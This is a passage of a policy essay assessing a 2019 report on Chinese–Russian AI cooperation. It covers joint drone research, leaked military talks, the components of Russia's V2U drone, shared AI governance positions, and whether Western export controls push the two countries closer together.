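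As with CSET's figures, the growth is steep and the total small, but the subject matter is more directly military. Evgeny Neretin, who heads a department at the Moscow Aviation Institute, has published repeatedly with researchers linked to Chinese defence laboratories, which helped pay for the research, according to Yurchenko. Some of the papers cover algorithms that let drones fight without a pilot. Newer ones cover how a group of drones can follow a target while holding formation, which a swarm would probably have to do. This is joint research on military AI, which Bendett and Kania did not find in 2019, but it is still at the stage of published algorithms. C4ADS classes drone automation as long-term cooperation.

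### A leaked proposal for AI weapons

In July 2026 The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde published an investigation into secret military talks between China and Russia. The Insider's *Shooting Starlink* draws on slides from a forum the two countries held on military technology in Guangzhou in November 2023, and on a document the two sides signed in Moscow in June 2023. An anonymous source passed on the first of the papers more than a year before publication.

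In one of the presentations, Li Rong of the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences discussed loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target. Li noted that China had 160 types from more than 50 manufacturers but almost no combat experience with them, while Russia had a great deal of battlefield data. Li proposed that Russia share that data and that China contribute AI and mass production, so that the two could jointly develop a new generation of autonomous swarms. Another Chinese speaker proposed a jointly developed armoured vehicle with AI-driven defences, an uncrewed turret and its own drone swarm.

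The proposed bargain is close to the one Bendett and Kania described in 2019, when they suggested that Russian lessons from Syria could be valuable to China. The Insider does not report that Russia accepted the proposal, or that anyone has paid for it or built a prototype. The document signed in Moscow on a joint air and missile defence system had gone further, setting performance targets and a timetable for negotiating a contract. Flight records confirm that the Chinese officials it names were in Moscow at the time. The leaked documents contain nothing comparable for AI munitions.

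The forums have taken place regularly since 2020, and nobody without a security clearance knew about them. A catalogue built from public announcements, like the report's, can overstate civilian cooperation and still miss military cooperation that both governments want to hide.

### Whose chips are in the V2U?

The Insider says the exchange has already shown results in a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it describes as running on Chinese AI modules. The drone can search for and select targets without an operator. It navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, so it relies less on satellite navigation, which Ukrainian forces can jam. An operator can also take control over a connection that uses a Ukrainian SIM card, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*.

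*Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's Defence Intelligence identified the drone's computer as a Leetop A203, a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin processor module from the American company NVIDIA. Most of the other parts the agency listed are Chinese, including the motor, the satellite navigation module and the solid-state drive. The camera sensor is from Sony in Japan, and a relay is from TE Connectivity in Ireland.

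Ukraine is a party to the war and wants other countries to tighten their export controls, but a list of components is fairly specific evidence. The list shows that Russia got advanced American computing hardware inside a Chinese product, but not who wrote the software that picks the targets or whether Chinese and Russian engineers designed anything together. The V2U is therefore stronger evidence of gaps in export controls than of a joint AI programme.

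### Russian help for Chinese weapons

There is clearer evidence of Russia helping China. Between 2022 and 2024, Russia's Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute tested model aircraft in its wind tunnels for Norinco, a large Chinese arms maker, and sent them back with the test data at least nine times. Yurchenko also describes a less certain case. According to trade records, SPLAV, a Russian maker of rocket launchers, sent Norinco technical documents for a "reconnaissance rocket" in 2014 and 2015, and apparently again in April 2022. The rocket was most likely designed to release a small drone in flight. In 2025 China unveiled a similar rocket-launched drone made by Norinco, which can reportedly operate in swarms, and Norinco tested another that is fired from a cannon. C4ADS believes the Russian documents sped up the work, but acknowledges basing this mainly on how much the systems look alike.

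ASPI's *The Sino-Russian partnership* (2026) claims more broadly that Russian defence technology and operational experience have accelerated China's military modernisation. It adds that Russia sometimes provided this technology and experience involuntarily, which recalls the old complaints about copying. Russian arms exports to China have fallen because China can now make more of what it used to buy.

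### The limits in 2026

China has been selective about what it gives in return. Maggard finds that China appears to have restricted cooperation on advanced weapons that did not serve its own technological ambitions, and that it needs Western markets, capital and technology more than it needs Russia. (Bendett advised on the C4ADS study, so its agreement with the 2019 report on China's dominance is not fully independent.) Lee predicted in 2022 that fear of sanctions would hold back commercial companies more than the two defence industries, which has been about right so far.

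In a fact sheet, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also describe cooperation on AI and other emerging technologies as selective. They see deepening cooperation on AI weapons, but their evidence is the same leaked documents that The Insider used, so the fact sheet doesn't confirm The Insider's account. They find that the imbalance between the two countries is growing. In 2023 China spent about 2.6% of its much larger economy on research and development, while Russia spent about 0.94% of its own. Russia has since lost scientists to emigration and cut its civilian research budget.

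According to the fact sheet, part of the Russian elite resents being the junior partner, and Russian intelligence services still worry about Chinese attempts to recruit sources and obtain military technology. The two armed forces have held at least 119 joint exercises since 2003 but still could not easily fight as a single force. The Commission's staff think these frictions will keep the two countries from integrating much further, but do not expect the frictions to reverse the growth in cooperation while both governments see the United States as their main rival.

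## What did the report add to the analysis of great-power competition in AI?

Bendett and Kania's 2019 report examined what China and Russia, both rivals of the United States, could do together that they could not do separately. Comparisons of national strength in AI usually set the United States against China or rank countries one by one, and Russia hardly counts in such rankings. Bendett and Kania reported in 2020 that German Klimenko of Russia's Chamber of Commerce and Industry had complained that Russia was in the top twenty at best and perhaps only in the top sixty.

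Bendett and Kania name computing power, data and skilled people as resources for AI, and a country may have plenty of one and little of another. They credit China with a lead in connected vehicles and in face and audio recognition, and Russia with strengths in industrial automation, surveillance, and defence and security applications. So a country with a small AI industry can still matter if it has something that a much stronger partner lacks.

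Two countries' strengths combine only if engineers, data or designs move between them, and Bendett and Kania give no estimate of how much moved, or of what China gained that it could not have developed alone. Counting countries in pairs is also awkward because Chinese researchers wrote far more AI papers with Americans than with Russians, as CSET later found, and in 2020 Bendett and Kania themselves called the United States "the primary center of gravity" in innovation. Treating China and Russia as a pair helps analysts notice transfers that a ranking would miss, but it is a poor way to judge who is ahead.

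The American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank in Washington, republished the report. In December, an article by Radu (2019) summarised the findings and quoted Kania, who saw "the potential for threat" because US national security strategy classed both countries as strategic competitors. The following year, Bendett and Kania wrote the fourth article in a series on Chinese–Russian defence cooperation organised by the Center for a New American Security.

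The report's influence on later work is hard to judge, since the invasion of Ukraine would have drawn attention to China–Russia cooperation anyway. Some analysts have since studied the two countries alongside Iran and North Korea, which also support Russia's war, but they are cautious about treating the four as a unit. Chivvis and Keating (2024), in *Cooperation Between China, Iran, North Korea, and Russia*, call them "far from a coherent bloc". According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Axis of Autocracy* (2025), the alignment rests more on shared interests and expediency than on trust.

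### Authoritarian innovation and its critics

Bendett and Kania also linked the two countries' technology to their form of government. A strong version of their argument would be that both governments want AI for censorship and surveillance, and can share methods of control at little risk to themselves, because a better filter for Russian websites does not threaten China as a better missile might. Both also promote cyber sovereignty, and they are more likely to get international rules that reflect it if they campaign together. A shared fear of liberal ideas could then keep them cooperating even if their disputes with the United States eased.

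The report's evidence for this was mostly about intentions. China's internet regulator and its Russian counterpart, Roskomnadzor, planned to sign a treaty on "combatting illegal internet content". Russia's deputy prime minister, Maxim Akimov, was interested in cooperation on cybersecurity and said that Russia kept "a close eye" on Chinese experience.

In *Beijing and Moscow's Durable Authoritarian Alignment*, a 2026 study from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Walker makes a broader case in which AI plays little part. He argues that Xi and Putin put the survival of their regimes above everything else. The two leaders have reportedly met more than 70 times, in person or by video, and their bureaucracies have built up links in the media, military affairs, the economy and governance. In a chapter on military ties, Mathieu Boulègue adds that the two governments have deepened their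 relations on domestic surveillance and the repression of dissent. Yet the study describes tactical coordination without a shared strategic vision, and it advises democracies not to treat the two governments' efforts to remake the global order as a unified project.

ASPI went further in March 2026, arguing that Russia and China had seen liberal ideology as a common threat since the early 1990s and that mistrust no longer limited their partnership.

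Lee, by contrast, sees few signs of a shared political project. China and Russia announced a strategic partnership in 1996, under Boris Yeltsin, long before Putin or Xi came to power. In Lee's account, they cooperate because both regard the United States as their main threat and want more options for dealing with it. Technology is central to this cooperation because the United States and its allies control much of what both countries need. Putin seems to have concluded that Russia is better off as China's junior partner than in a world dominated by the United States.

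The partnership's early start is a good argument against tracing it to Xi and Putin, but a weaker one against the narrower claim about technology, because cooperation in the 1990s was largely about borders and weapons. The two explanations also overlap. ASPI argues that China and Russia fear the United States partly because its ideas could undermine their governments. If so, the threat Lee describes depends partly on what kind of governments they are.

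Still, the explanations lead to different expectations. If China and Russia cooperate because both are authoritarian, they should be working closely together on surveillance, propaganda and rules for AI, even where this does little to help them counter American military power.

Much of the evidence on domestic surveillance shows China and Russia taking similar measures rather than joint ones. *Digital authoritarianism in China and Russia*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes a Chinese regulation of December 2019 that makes buyers of new smartphones scan their faces. A Russian law requiring preinstalled apps on phones, computers and smart televisions came into force in July 2020, and neither government needed the other's help for these measures. In 2020, Bendett and Kania wrote of "parallels" in the use of AI for coercion and censorship, softening their 2019 claim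 that the two governments were cooperating on the techniques. They also pointed out that democracies had begun to track their populations during the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes it harder to call a technology authoritarian because of what it does.

Alexander Gabuev and Leonid Kovachich found in 2021 that Chinese and Russian online propagandists also mostly worked separately. In its 2026 fact sheet, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says the two countries are increasingly synchronising their information campaigns, and cites a 2025 joint statement that condemned Golden Dome, an American missile defence plan. Diplomats can agree on such a statement without any contact between the people who run social media accounts, so this example doesn't overturn the 2021 finding.

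The evidence of a common political purpose is better in international rules for AI. The two governments held talks on military AI in 2024. Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Xi and Putin supported a central role for the United Nations in governing AI and stressed respect for national sovereignty. This position comes close to extending cyber sovereignty to AI. Lozinskaya (2026) of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports that at their May 2026 summit the two countries pledged to deepen cooperation on AI, including its military applications and global governance. Their joint statement also promised stronger efforts against cybercrime, according to MLex's *China, Russia pledge closer AI, cybersecurity ties during Putin Visit* (2026).

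Two months later, in July, Russia signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, reports that 29 countries signed. Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela were among them, but so was Brazil, which is a democracy. At least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Russia's signature shows support for a Chinese plan, but not that the two countries are designing rules together. The agreement is also some way from a working system of AI rules.

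China does not always consult Russia about such plans. Evgeny Roshchin recounts in the CEPA study that when Xi presented a Global Governance Initiative in 2025, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had received no briefing beforehand. The two governments also disagreed over the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 with China's endorsement and despite Russia's active opposition.

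In the May 2026 statement, as carried by Xinhua, China and Russia each support the other's freedom to choose its own social system and path of development. This position fits two governments that want to protect their own systems better than two that want to spread a common one. Lee's account better explains why they cooperate, while their form of government helps explain why their joint positions on AI emphasize sovereignty so heavily.

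### What Bendett and Kania recommended

Bendett and Kania addressed their advice to democracies, especially the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They wanted these governments to:

- track Chinese–Russian technology projects, with enough expertise on both countries to see past "the hype of media headlines";
- coordinate export controls, the screening of investments, and restrictions on research with military-linked institutions in China and Russia;
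- share more data and research with one another, and spend more on science and technical education;
- promote norms for AI that fit liberal values, and respond together to the Chinese and Russian case for cyber sovereignty.

Tracking is the easiest of these to defend, since the report could not establish how much the partnership had produced. CSET's count of joint papers is the sort of work the report called for. In 2020 Bendett and Kania also urged the US government to reconsider its June 2019 decision to decommission the Open Source Enterprise, which collected publicly available foreign information.

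Bendett and Kania argue that sharing data among allies could help with "important applications of AI", but they don't specify which data or which applications. In 2020, they expanded their advice on norms, adding that democracies also had to make progress on norms at home.

That year they also made a new proposal, for "limited and carefully calibrated scientific collaboration" between the United States and both rivals on subjects such as global public health. They cited as a precedent the work American and Soviet scientists did together during the Cold War. They noted that Russian officials were presenting scientific ties with the United States as a possible counterbalance to Russia's growing dependence on China. Collaboration might therefore have loosened the Sino-Russian partnership a little, as well as producing useful science. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since made collaboration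 with Russia much harder.

### Does pressure unite the two countries?

The recommendation on export controls is in tension with the rest of the report. If American pressure drives China and Russia together, more pressure could strengthen the partnership that worries Bendett and Kania.

Bendett and Kania argue for coordination among allies because Chinese industrial espionage is a global problem that no country can stop alone. This is a good reason for allies to adopt the same controls, but it does not answer the objection that controls could push China and Russia closer. In 2020 they acknowledged that the partnership could undermine American controls and sanctions. They still recommended controls, and did not weigh the benefit against the risk of strengthening the partnership.

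They could have replied that controls may bring China and Russia together and still leave both worse off, if the West can withhold more than the two can give each other. Lee thinks a Chinese–Russian bloc alone would be unlikely to compete with the larger group of advanced economies around the United States. The report's own catalogue contains few results, which also suggests that the two countries have limited ability to make up for what the West withholds.

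According to Lee, China may limit its exchanges with Russia to avoid further restrictions on its own access to Western markets and technology, but this motive will weaken as Western economies cut their ties with China. A threatened sanction can restrain China more than one already in force. Huawei's behavior largely fits this pattern, since it expanded in Russia after the United States listed it in 2019, then retreated in 2022 to avoid tighter controls.

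Pressure also seems to have changed the kind of cooperation. In the CEPA study, Walker writes that trade between China and Russia grew by roughly 70% over the five years from 2021. Chinese direct investment in Russia averaged only about $400 million a year in 2022 and 2023, down from about $1.2 billion a year between 2011 and 2018. Tamás Matura, who wrote the study's chapter on the economy, attributes the low investment partly to fear of secondary sanctions, which penalise companies in other countries for dealing with a sanctioned one. He also thinks that Russia has few technologies or brands that Chinese companies want to buy.

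Western pressure has encouraged the commercial ties that are easiest to end, and discouraged many of the joint ventures and research centres that Bendett and Kania catalogued. A company can stop selling goods at short notice, but it can't easily recover money it has put into a laboratory or factory. Chips may make Russia more dependent on China than other trade does. After the May 2026 summit, Russia announced that it hoped to run its flagship AI model on Chinese chips, according to Lozinskaya. If that happens, export controls will have helped to bring about this cooperation.

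Pressure is not the only cause of the partnership, however. ASPI argues that China and Russia were already preparing to undermine the liberal order when Western governments still hoped that engagement would liberalise them. Its claim that neither country faced pushback in 2014 is overstated, given the sanctions over Crimea. But if ASPI is right about the earlier period, lifting controls would not end the partnership. ASPI also accepts that new groupings of democracies, such as the AUKUS defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, gave the partnership "additional impetus".

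Maggard of C4ADS suggests that the US government should instead deal with the Chinese and Russian governments separately, to introduce friction into their exchanges of weapons technology and expertise, and should work with allies to speed up their own innovation. This approach relies on China needing the West more than it needs Russia. An initiative of US European Command funded *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026), which examined how Russian leaders perceive the differences between the two countries' interests.

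According to the CEPA study, China and Russia are unlikely to be divided over their core aims, such as preventing a Russian defeat in Ukraine, but division is more plausible where their interests are conditional. Particular weapons technologies probably fall into the second category, because Russia still fears that China will copy its technology and has little to gain from helping China's arms industry overtake its own.

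Maggard's advice can work only while China has Western trade to protect. The more the United States and its allies cut China off, the less they can offer or threaten to withdraw to encourage restraint towards Russia. Coordinated controls are therefore easier to defend when they are narrow enough to leave China with trade it wants to keep.
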